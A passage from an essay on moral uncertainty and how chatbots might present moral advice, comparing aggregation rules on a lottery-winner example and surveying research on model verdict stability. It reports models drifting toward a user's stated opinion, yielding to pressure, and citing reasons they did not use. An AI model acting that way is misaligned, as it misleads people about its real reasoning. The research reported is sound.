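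Changing where a theory's scale starts can change the result of Leicht's rule, though it makes no difference to expected choiceworthiness. If each theory's scale starts at its worst available option, the impartial scores become 990, 495 and 0 and the family scores become 0, 18 and 20. The totals are then 27 for the charity, 42 for the split and 32 for the family, so the winner should split the money. Leicht lets a theory with no natural zero use any starting point that keeps its scores from being negative, so in a case like this whoever writes down the numbers can decide the verdict. For gifts, burning the money is a sensible zero, and that favours the charity. A sensible zero is harder to identify when someone is deciding whether to tell a friend a painful truth.

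### Parliaments and bargains

In 2009 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online post about developing the idea, calls it under-specified, and the missing details matter. In a parliament of 100, the winner's family theory would have 60 delegates, and under majority voting they could send all the money to the relatives without negotiating.

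Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. Without a deal, the charity would have a 40 per cent chance and the family 60 per cent. This lottery is worth 406 on the impartial theory and 52 on the family theory. The split is worth 505 and 58, so both groups do better by agreeing to vote for it, and if all the delegates do, it is certain to be chosen. The majority compromises because it could lose the lottery. The calculation needs no exchange rate between the theories, since it compares 505 only with 406 and 58 only with 52. Newberry and Ord argue that other rules for moral uncertainty can be understood as parliaments with different procedures.

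A simpler compromise is to divide the money by credence, giving 40 per cent to the charity and 60 per cent to the relatives. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, philanthropists already use something like this to distribute billions of dollars. If the charity's good grows steadily with the size of the gift, this division is worth 406 on the impartial theory, the same as the lottery, so the impartial delegates would have no reason to accept it. Many moral choices also can't be divided. Doug, who could save ten lives by lying, has to either lie or tell the truth.

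Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set voting aside and treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a version of the Nash solution, a standard tool of bargaining theory. It starts from a breakdown point, which is what happens if the parties can't agree, and measures how much each option gains over that point on each theory. With credences as bargaining power, the formula is:

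Bargaining score of A = (gain on theory 1)^C₁ × (gain on theory 2)^C₂ × …

Multiplying one theory's scores by 50 raises every option's bargaining score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But the ranking can change with the breakdown point, which is what happens if the theories fail to agree. If the money is burned, the charity scores 1000^0.4 × 40^0.6, or about 145, against 138 for the split and 29 for the family. If the 40–60 lottery is held instead, only the split is better than the lottery on both theories, so it wins. Neither the theories nor the credences determine which breakdown point is right.

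The outcome also depends on how many decisions the negotiation covers. If the parties bargain over all of the winner's future decisions at once, the impartial side might give up this money in return for more influence over the winner's career. A chatbot that knows about only one decision can't work out such a deal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have become less sure that bargaining is the weaker approach. In an early version of their paper, they tentatively concluded that expected choiceworthiness was better overall, though they found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism. In the published abstract, they leave the question open and report that the bargaining model does much of what they had hoped, as does expected choiceworthiness when the structure of each theory's scores sets the exchange rate.

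### One set of credences, three verdicts

The credences and the original scores are the same in every row of this table. The totals are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Charity | Split | Family | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 424 | 237 | 40 | Charity |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Family |
| Equal range | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.60 | Split |
| Equal variance | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | Split |
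| Fixed sum, scores as given | 42 | 35 | 23 | Charity |
| Fixed sum, worst option at zero | 27 | 42 | 32 | Split |
| Bargaining, money burned if talks fail | 145 | 138 | 29 | Charity |

A chatbot could defend any of the three gifts as the result of weighing both theories by their credences. When it reports one gift, it has also chosen a rule for weighing the theories, and that choice affects which gift wins as much as the credences of 0.4 and 0.6 do.

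We can't choose among these methods by mathematics, because every candidate has faults. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a voting rule without an element of chance can meet two modest conditions only if one voter dictates the result. The conditions are that the rule respects unanimous preferences and that adding an option never changes which of the existing options wins. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues that, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, every method of deciding under moral uncertainty produces pathological results. Gustafsson's argument about foreseeable changes of mind is also an objection to the Borda count and equal variance.

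The split comes first or second in every row, but choosing it for that reason treats the rules as voters and requires a further rule for counting their votes. A chatbot can more safely report whether the verdict depends on the rule. Here the winner does depend on the rule, and the reason is easy to explain: the charity wins if the impartial theory's much larger numbers can be taken at face value.

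### Voting rules in AI systems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built these rules into AI agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems. Each moral theory supplied its own rewards, and they saw no principled way to put these on one scale. One of their methods, Nash voting, gives each theory a separate learner with an equal budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions, and scales the votes by credence. The learners vote tactically. A learner may spend its whole budget on a slight preference, and an option that is nobody's favourite can't win, even if it is the best compromise. If the winner's gift were the only decision, the family theory's learner could put all its votes on the family, and the other learner could not stop it.

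Leicht dismisses tactical voting because a theory is not an agent and has no interest in misrepresenting itself. That holds when a person does the calculations, but not when a developer trains a separate learner to get the best results for each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, variance voting, prevents these tactics by calculating each theory's votes from its estimates of future value. They found that variance voting was less resistant than Nash voting to adding irrelevant options, though Nash voting often failed to settle into a stable pattern.

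In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) looked for decision rules that a theory with a tiny credence can't control. In their example, a firefighting robot can either save a collapsed person in one room or open another room, where there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are trapped. Its designers give utilitarianism a credence of 0.99 and a duty-based theory 0.01.

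| | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the closed room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Save the collapsed person | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The 1 per cent theory determines the choice. Szabo and colleagues prove that, on their definition, expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be, and choosing the option with the highest weighted median score isn't fanatical at all. The weighted median is the middle score when each theory's score is weighted by its credence. The robot would therefore use the utilitarian scores and open the closed room.

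The winner's case shows a drawback of the median. With two theories, the middle score always belongs to the one with more than half the credence, so the winner's money goes to the family by 60 points to 58. The median ignores the large loss on the impartial theory, as My Favourite Theory does. Szabo and colleagues also propose a less drastic rule that trims extreme scores before averaging the rest. Both proposals assume that the theories already share a scale.

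In *Automated Parliaments* (2023), Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a parliament of language models for contentious questions, such as how twenty people stranded on an island should share limited food. Delegates for duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics each write an answer, then take turns revising the others' answers. Each delegate scores every finished answer from 0 to 1. The scores are weighted by the credence in each delegate's theory, and the answer with the highest total wins. This scoring makes the system closer to expected choiceworthiness with capped scores than to Newberry and Ord's lottery.

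Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, where the parliament's error was 57.3 per cent lower than the baseline's. Only the parliament's models saw worked examples, so the examples may explain much of the gain. The test doesn't show whether the delegates can find good compromises. Ouwerx and colleagues also warn that a delegate might insert a sentence calling the previous answer immoral and then substitute its own.

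Adding up votes can also go wrong if the weights change from one option to the next, which is why the robot in *Accounting for Context* chose a room that both of its theories ranked lower. Szabo and Modgil multiply each credence by the theory's reliability in the circumstances, then rescale the results to add up to 1. They prove that when credences adjust freely in this way, a wide class of rules, including expected choiceworthiness, can overrule a unanimous preference, and the Borda count can too.

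### Which compromises people endorse

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer to combine conflicting interests by adding or multiplying. Participants chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another cut it by $51 for everyone. Adding the savings favours the first proposal, by 203 to 153, but multiplying them, as the Nash solution does, favours the second, by 132,651 to 10,201.

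Four sets of 102 participants saw the numbers alone, with a chart showing the sums as areas, with a chart showing the products as volumes, or with both charts. Each set gave 216 responses to scenarios where the two methods disagreed.

| What participants saw | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
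| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |

Guessing would have produced about 33 per cent for each proposal. People strongly preferred the product even with the area chart, which makes the sum easier to see. GPT-4, the most capable of the five language models tested, favoured the product more often than people did. But when both methods picked the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it less reliably than people did.

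This is evidence about fairness between people, and only indirectly about moral theories. A group that gets $1 while others get $101 has a complaint, but no one is worse off merely because a theory loses a vote. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for an even division. All the participants were adults in the United States. Moore and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when one person is torn between values, though the same assumptions may not hold.

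Moore and colleagues also checked existing data, where the two methods disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, and in 3 of 291 cases from another collection. When they generated outcomes at random between 1 and 101, the methods disagreed 17 per cent of the time. They treat these figures as rough, because the rate depends heavily on how someone turns a dilemma into numbers.

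## The case for listing what each theory implies

A per-theory list doesn't depend on any rule for combining theories, such as voting or bargaining. "On the impartial view, the charity is the better gift" is true whether or not the Borda count is a good rule, and it doesn't require converting one theory's units of value into another's. An AI that doesn't know how to combine the theories can still write an accurate list. To give an overall verdict, it would have to choose a rule that many philosophers would reject.

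A list also makes it easier to disagree with the AI. Suppose the 40 and 60 per cent are the AI's own credences, and the person asking is 99 per cent sure that family comes first. Then even expected choiceworthiness is higher for the family, by 59.5 points to 49.6. The person can replace the AI's 60 with their own 99 if they see the list, but if they hear only "give to the charity", they can't tell that the advice depends on a number they reject.

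People may also learn more from seeing the reasoning. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) imagine two friends, Sonja and Rahij, deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij notices that it is raining. If he tells Sonja, her knowledge depends on his reliability, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. Someone given a bare verdict likewise depends on the adviser's reliability. Landes and colleagues worry that people who follow moral advice without knowing the reasons for it get no practice at moral judgment, much as people who always use GPS lose their ability to find their way. If the adviser later becomes unavailable, they are no better at deciding for themselves.

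A list is like pointing only if it includes arguments. The specimen list has none, so the winner has to take "40 per cent likely to be right" on trust, as they would a verdict. It would help to add that a stranger's child with malaria suffers as much as a niece would, and that someone who treats their own relatives as strangers seems to be getting something wrong. Landes and colleagues prefer a Socratic adviser, which asks people questions instead of telling them what to do.

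The number of people asking also matters, because a chatbot with mistaken views about family duty could mislead millions in the same direction, while a friend with those views misleads only a few. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy" and gives the assistant's goal as helping humanity, not shaping it. This argument is weaker for lists that include the AI's own credences. If millions of people read that the family view is 60 per cent likely, and most of them round it up, the AI has moved them in the same direction without recommending anything. A list avoids this if it leaves the credences out or uses the asker's own.

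### Overton pluralism

AI researchers have a related aim called Overton pluralism, which is for one answer to cover the whole range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider acceptable in public debate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, contrast this aim with two others, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An answer that meets the Overton aim covers each position that has real support, such as expanding them widely, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. A distributional model gives each view as often as people hold it, so if half the residents want a wide expansion, it recommends one in half of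 its answers.

None of these is the same as a list with credences. For the lottery winner, the differences might look like this, with an invented survey figure:

| Kind of answer | Example | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | "Reasonable people would give to the charity, give to family or divide the money." | It leaves out a reasonable view |
| Distributional pluralism | "70 per cent of people would give to family." | A survey finds a different share |
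| List with credences | "The family view is 60 per cent likely to be right." | The arguments support a different credence |

Overton pluralism doesn't require any probabilities. A view belongs in the answer because people hold it and can defend it, even if the AI thinks it is probably false. The answer can also include conclusions that no theory ranks first, such as dividing the money. A list of each theory's top option would leave that out, just as it would leave out splitting the drug between Susan's two patients.

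It is hard to show that an answer covers the range of views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can produce many different answers and still miss one of those views, so someone has to find out what people think and compare the answers with it. Of the 29 works that met their strictest criteria, only four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those four examined a particular country or social group. There is therefore little research on whether a chatbot would include, for example, one community's distinctive view of what a lottery winner owes to cousins.

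### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to answer contested moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by giving context "without taking a stance". The context includes laws, social norms and cultural perspectives. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. If someone asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that these are wrong. OpenAI also warned against false neutrality on questions with no real moral ambiguity. If a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, the model should answer yes.

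In one of OpenAI's examples, which is closer to the winner's situation, a user's feelings have changed and they wonder whether this means a relationship is over. OpenAI marks "Honestly? Yes" as a violation because it answers the question for the user, and prefers a reply that helps them think back to when things began to change. By that standard, a chatbot should help the winner think about the two gifts and leave the decision to them.

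These instructions are defaults. A developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models can have it argue from one moral viewpoint, and OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that only explicit instructions should override the default of objectivity, so that any change of viewpoint is visible. It also argues that models often face questions with no moral answer that everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make. This is a good reason not to impose an answer, but disagreement doesn't show that all the answers are equally good. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty mostly assume that some answers are correct and that we don't yet know which.

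OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, which it describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the new version, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. One of the spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

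Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically similar. According to a passage he quotes, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency by substituting its own judgment. A chatbot that used Makins's method would therefore have to ask about the winner's desires instead of guessing them.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions, treat moral intuitions as data, and help people reason better. The common feeling that it is wrong to leave one's parents in poverty while helping strangers is then some evidence for the family theory, even if nobody can state the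 principle behind it. The constitution doesn't set a format for moral answers, so Claude could give the winner a verdict, a list or a question to think about. Neither company asks for numerical credences.

Askell and Carlsmith also explain why they avoid narrow rules that a model doesn't understand. A model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't help them, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A strict rule against taking a stance on moral questions might similarly teach the model to be evasive in general.

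### The work left to the reader

A winner who reads a list still has to combine the theories, and philosophers who have spent years on the problem disagree about how to do that. The winner may not have known the theories before reading the list, and may have asked a chatbot because they were already stuck.

A defender of lists can reply that the winner has information the AI lacks, such as how much they would want to help their family if the impartial theory were true. And if Harman and Weatherson are right, the arguments for each view matter more than any calculation. These are good reasons for an AI to ask questions and include arguments, but not to leave the multiplication to the winner, since the AI can do it faster and more reliably.

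If a list gives credences but no stakes, the natural way to use it is to follow the theory with the highest credence. This rule is called My Favourite Theory, and the reader adopts it without having heard of it or its faults. Leaving out the credences doesn't solve the problem, since a reader may then treat the theories as equally likely or choose whichever one supports what they already wanted to do. For example, a winner who already planned to give the money to relatives can find a respectable theory in the list that supports doing so.

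Adding the stakes under each theory partly solves this problem. The winner can then see that the less probable theory might matter more, but still has to decide whether it does.

### Which theories appear, and how much space they get

Someone has to decide which theories go on the list. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a set of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning with the help of the philosopher Peter Railton, a co-author. The grounds include ethical theories, systems of values and ways of handling conflicts between them. A language model chooses the grounds that fit a situation and reasons from them in the user's language. In one example, the model was given the same situation in two languages and chose first-principles reasoning in English and contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement, in Korean.

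Lee and colleagues see this kind of variation as a strength because the model adapts to the user's culture, and it may well be one when people want to know what their community expects. It is harder to defend in a list that reports how likely each theory is to be right, because translating an argument about what we owe to strangers doesn't make it stronger or weaker. Two lottery winners with the same relatives and prize could get different theories because they asked in different languages.

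A developer can also influence readers by leaving a view out. The winner's list, for example, has no entry for the view that benefits to badly off people count for more. OpenAI counts selectively omitting viewpoints as a form of steering. Verdicts have the same problem, because an AI has to choose which theories to combine, but a reader can at least notice that a list is missing something.

Lists also make it easier to spot when the result depends on how someone has divided the theories. If the developer has split the family theory in two, a reader can see that both versions favour the family and add their credences together. An AI that silently follows My Favourite Theory would not add them.

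How much space to give each theory is a separate problem. Two paragraphs of equal length can suggest that two views have equal merit, even if one has far better arguments. Stating the credence in each theory helps. OpenAI also tells its models to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. But acceptance and evidence can conflict. If most people think family comes first but the better arguments favour impartiality, no division of the space can be proportional to both.

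Neither measure takes stakes into account. Even with a credence of 5 per cent, the impartial theory would determine the verdict under expected choiceworthiness, so a developer who gave it one sentence in twenty would barely explain the view that mattered most. It would be better to give an unlikely theory enough space to show why it matters, and then to say plainly that it is unlikely.

### Considerations instead of theories

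Most people who have to choose between helping relatives and helping strangers think about their mother's leaking roof, a cousin who once lent them rent money, or children dying of a disease that a cheap net could prevent. They don't think about theories, so a list of theories may not seem to answer their question.

The list could use considerations instead, but these usually aren't rivals in the way that complete theories are. The winner can be certain that both relatives and strangers matter, so it would make no sense to give those two considerations credences of 60 and 40 per cent. The winner is unsure how much more the relatives matter.

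On the impartial theory, the gift to the charity scores 1000 in the winner's table and the gift to the family scores 10, so the charity gift does 100 times as much good. If the only question is how to weigh relatives' wellbeing against strangers', the family should get the money only if a relative's wellbeing counts for more than 100 times as much as a stranger's.

The family theory meets this condition. If burning the money scores 0, the theory gives 60 points to 10 units of good for relatives and 40 points to 1000 units of good for strangers. That is 6 points per unit for relatives and 0.04 for strangers, a ratio of 150. The winner's credences therefore amount to a 40 per cent chance that the right ratio is 1 and a 60 per cent chance that it is 150, which gives an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 150 = 90.4. If a stranger's wellbeing is worth the same on both theories, the charity wins narrowly,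 because it does 100 times as much good and would need to do only 90.4 times as much to tie.

So a chatbot could ask the winner whether a relative's wellbeing matters more than 100 times as much as a stranger's. The winner can think about this without having heard of any moral theory, and some people who feel strongly about family may be surprised by how high the number has to be. But comparing wellbeing leaves out other reasons to give a relative the money, such as a promise to pay for a niece's education.

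### A verdict with its workings

An AI can also recommend a gift and show how it reached the recommendation. If the winner has already told the chatbot their credences, such an answer might run:

> I would give the money to the malaria charity, though this depends on how I weighed two moral views. On the impartial view, everyone's wellbeing counts equally and the charity is much better, so I score it at 1000 and your family at 10. On the family view, you have special duties to your relatives and giving to them is a little better, so I score your family at 60 and the charity at 40. You told me that you find the impartial view 40 per cent likely and the family view 60 per cent. I multiplied each score by the probability of its view and added the results, which gives the charity 424 points and your family 40. Philosophers call choosing the option with the highest total "maximising expected choiceworthiness".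 I would choose your family instead if you found the impartial view less than 2 per cent likely, or if I have made its scores more than 33 times too large compared with the family view's. There is no agreed way to compare the two views' scores. I would also choose your family if I simply followed the view you find more likely.

This answer contains everything in the specimen list, so the winner can still disagree with it by changing the credences, questioning the scores or rejecting the rule. The last paragraph matters most, because it shows which disagreements would change the recommendation. For example, lowering the credence in the impartial view from 40 to 25 per cent wouldn't change it, but simply acting on the most likely view would.

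The answer also takes a side, which OpenAI discourages by default on contested moral questions. OpenAI does allow a model to take a side on request, and the winner did ask where the money should go. A more cautious answer would begin "If you accept this way of weighing the two views, the charity is the better gift", which states what the rule implies without endorsing it.

An AI's stated reasons for a verdict are useful only if they are its real reasons. Lee and colleagues give an example where they weren't. Off-duty firefighters in Oregon had cut down 25 alder trees, and their chief thought he could take some of the wood for himself. A language model had to judge whether punishing the chief was acceptable to someone who valued ethical conduct in public service but also believed in forgiving honest mistakes. The model selected ten grounds but mentioned only two in its reasoning, both supporting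 the enforcement of ethical standards. It answered that punishing him was acceptable, although the correct answer was that the case was ambiguous.

Lee and colleagues also found that naming the grounds first didn't reliably lead to better answers. Across three sets of moral questions, it slightly raised the average score of one model and lowered the scores of two others. All three improved on average only after further training on examples where their reasoning had led to the correct answer. The models behind leading chatbots are much larger and may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an AI used every theory it mentions.

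The winner can check the arithmetic in the specimen, but can't tell from it whether the AI started with the 1000 or chose it to support a conclusion it had already reached.

### Length and false precision

The combined answer is about 180 words, compared with 66 for the specimen list and 26 for the specimen verdict. It covers only two theories and two gifts, and each further theory would need its own scores and perhaps its own condition for reversing the verdict. Many people would read only the first sentence and get little more than the bare verdict.

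OpenAI's advice on disclosing the side effects of an action suggests a way to shorten it. When the details are extensive, the model should summarise the key points first and offer the rest on request. For the winner, the summary might be:

> I would give to the charity. You think your family should probably come first, but overlooking strangers would be a much worse mistake than overlooking your family. If the two mistakes seem about equally bad to you, I would give to your family instead.

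This takes 42 words and keeps the two most important facts, that the charity is favored because of its stakes and that the winner might reasonably see those stakes differently. It leaves out the rule's name and the size of the margin, which the winner can ask for.

The short version also avoids giving a false impression of precision. A score of 424 looks like a measurement, but the AI made up the numbers behind it. The conditions for reversing the verdict seem precise too, and each is accurate only if everything else stays the same. If the winner lowers their credence in the impartial view, a much smaller error in the scores is enough to change the answer:

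| Credence in the impartial view | The family wins if the impartial scores are too large by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 33 |
| 20 per cent | 12.4 |
| 10 per cent | 5.5 |
| 5 per cent | 2.6 |

A credence of 10 per cent and scores six times too large would together reverse the verdict, and neither is extreme. A winner who reads "less than 2 per cent" and "more than 33 times" might wrongly conclude that the verdict is safe unless something extreme is true.

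An AI can reduce this problem by giving the range in which its verdict holds. It could tell the winner that the charity comes out ahead as long as they find the impartial view at least 20 per cent likely, even if its scores are ten times too large. That covers both kinds of error without citing the figure of 424. It works well here because the charity's lead is so large. If the lead were small, almost any honest range would include some numbers that put the family ahead, and the AI would do better to explain that the choice is close than to recommend a gift.

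## Whether a model's moral credences are steady enough to report

In the longest sample answer, the winner had already told the chatbot that the impartial view seemed 40 per cent likely and the family view 60 per cent. Many people who ask a moral question have no such numbers, so the AI has to supply its own. If it lists the theories with its credence in each, the person asking will probably take "60 per cent" as its considered opinion. An overall verdict uses the same credences without showing them. If the AI would have given the family view 45 per cent an hour later, or in reply to slightly different wording, neither the list nor the verdict reports a settled opinion.

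### Three numbers that look alike

"60 per cent for the family view" could be a stated credence, the AI's answer when asked how likely the view is to be correct. It could be the frequency of an answer, if someone asks the AI a hundred times where the money should go and 60 replies favour the family. Or it could be the share of people in a survey who hold the view.

How often an AI gives an answer can't stand in for its credence, because the frequency also depends on the rule the AI follows. Given the winner's scores, an AI with a credence of 0.6 in the family view would always recommend the charity if it maximised expected choiceworthiness, and always recommend the family if it followed the most credible theory. Counting its answers would wrongly suggest a credence of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

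A survey measures how many people hold a moral view. Wide agreement may be some evidence that the view is right, but how much depends on whether people reached it independently and thought about it carefully. An AI would need an argument for how much weight the agreement deserves before basing a credence on the survey.

Researchers sometimes have to distinguish these numbers in each other's work. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) discusses a method that has a model write several answers at once, each with a probability. One test of the method compared those probabilities with how often each answer, such as the name of a US state, appears in a body of text, so it checked a frequency rather than the probability that the answer is true. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) gives each case three scores that add up to 1, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and duty-based ethics. These aren't credences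 either, because they describe how well each theory fits the case.

A very predictable answer can also be mistaken for a confident one. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much probability eight models put on their most likely answer to moral questions with a seven-point scale. The figure was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But a model could also score 0.98 by almost always choosing the middle of the scale, which would mean it was consistently undecided.

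### What a stated credence is worth

A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 60 per cent of the claims it calls 60 per cent likely are true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found commercial models overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. Nobody can check moral credences this way, whether an AI's or a person's, but if the pattern carries over to moral questions, a model's credence in its preferred theory will tend to be too high.

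A model's stated confidence can also stay the same while its opinion changes. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 replies from a small open model to variants of a trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to save several people but kill another. Every reply included a confidence rating, and in one group of prompts all the ratings were 8 or 9 out of 10. Yet the model recommended pulling the lever in some variants and made no definite choice in others.

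Models don't always act on the confidence they state. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers on factual tests. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is reasonable, but they failed to abstain when that confidence implied they should. An AI might likewise report a moral credence of 40 per cent and then reach its verdict without using it. This may be improving. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models had far fewer conflicts between stated probabilities and choices, such as calling an event 60 per cent likely but refusing a favourable bet on it.

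### How easily verdicts change

Most of the evidence on stability concerns verdicts. An early study, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), surveyed language models on moral scenarios, 680 of them ambiguous. It measured how likely a model was to choose each action and how consistent its choices were.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 each judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote the dilemmas while keeping the conflict the same. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten versions and agreed that all of them had preserved it. The researchers also varied the instructions, using a smaller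 sample. The last three rows of the table come from 100 texts in that sample that nobody had rewritten.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same request three times) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence that might sway the judgment | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
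| Instructions moved to the system prompt, where developers put standing orders | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Small edits changed the models' answers no more than asking again did. Retelling the same events in another voice changed them much more. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious, and he ended by asking whether he was at fault. When that question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

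Verdicts were unstable mostly in ambiguous cases. When the researchers altered the text, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for verdicts against the other party. A rewrite was also about twice as likely to change the verdict on dilemmas where a model gave varied answers to the same text. An AI could therefore detect much of its own instability by generating several answers and comparing them before it replied.

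The instructions matter to the choice between formats because a list followed by a recommendation puts the explanation before the verdict. If that order changes more than a fifth of verdicts, we can't assume that a list and a bare verdict express the same underlying opinion. The 55 per cent figure is less certain, because a model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66 per cent of them. Still, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent when nobody asked for a verdict. A winner who only describes the choice may get sympathy and practical advice from a model that would have taken a side if asked.

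In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in conversation. They simulated 48,000 exchanges with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 200 dilemmas from MoReBench. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. A judging model scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

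All four models ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather, and they generally changed their advice when the user added a relevant fact. But none passed every test. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the reasons across two messages reversed it in 10 to 24 per cent. The researchers ran each model with a single random seed, so some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. But the order effect had a consistent direction when the reasons came in separate messages, with models favouring the later one. A winner who mentions the malaria charity first and the relatives in a second message might get different advice from one who does the reverse.

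The user's own opinion had a smaller effect. When users said what they thought they should do, GPT and both Gemini models moved towards that view by 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale on average, while Claude showed no significant shift. Models also used more language that justified the user's view. This is particularly risky for a list of theories, because the credences could stay at 40 and 60 while the arguments under each theory shifted towards the user's view.

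A model may change its answer to a moral question under pressure even when it is highly confident. In an exploratory analysis, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) looked at answers that models had given with more than 90 per cent confidence. Under strong nudging, the paper's measure of compliance was 41.2 per cent on moral questions and 19.3 per cent on factual ones.

### When a frequency measures something else

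Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, shows that the frequency of a model's answer can be badly misleading. He repeated an earlier study in which GPT-4o seemed less utilitarian than a model trained to reason before answering. The original prompt named the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time. It answered yes every time when Himmelreich described the situation in full, and 99 per cent of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

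GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever 14 per cent of the time and no only 17 per cent of the time. In the other replies it refused or gave no clear answer, so the 14 per cent shouldn't be read as a credence, which would imply that GPT-4o thought pulling the lever was probably wrong. Himmelreich attributes these other replies to safety training triggered by a request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the refusals disappeared with the full description, which changed only how the prompt introduced the problem. He also found that the same version of GPT-4o had said yes to the same prompt 30 per cent of the time nine days earlier, possibly because OpenAI had changed its safety filters in between.

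Some changes of wording should change the answer. GPT-4o-mini said yes 7 per cent of the time when asked whether to push a person off a footbridge to save others, and 92 per cent of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible. These answers are compatible, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do. The reasoning models were steady when asked about pulling the lever, saying yes 86 to 100 per cent of the time under every wording. They were not steady on the footbridge, where o3-mini said yes between 2 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the wording.

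Some moral advice is steadier than these cases suggest, including advice close to what the winner needs. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) tested ten configurations of seven models on a question about giving money away. The models' answers leaned strongly towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available, and slight changes in wording didn't seem to alter this. So a chatbot might recommend the malaria charity quite reliably. The winner could learn little from this about the chatbot's credence in the impartial view, since a model with only 5 per cent credence could do the same.

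### Model answers and human opinion

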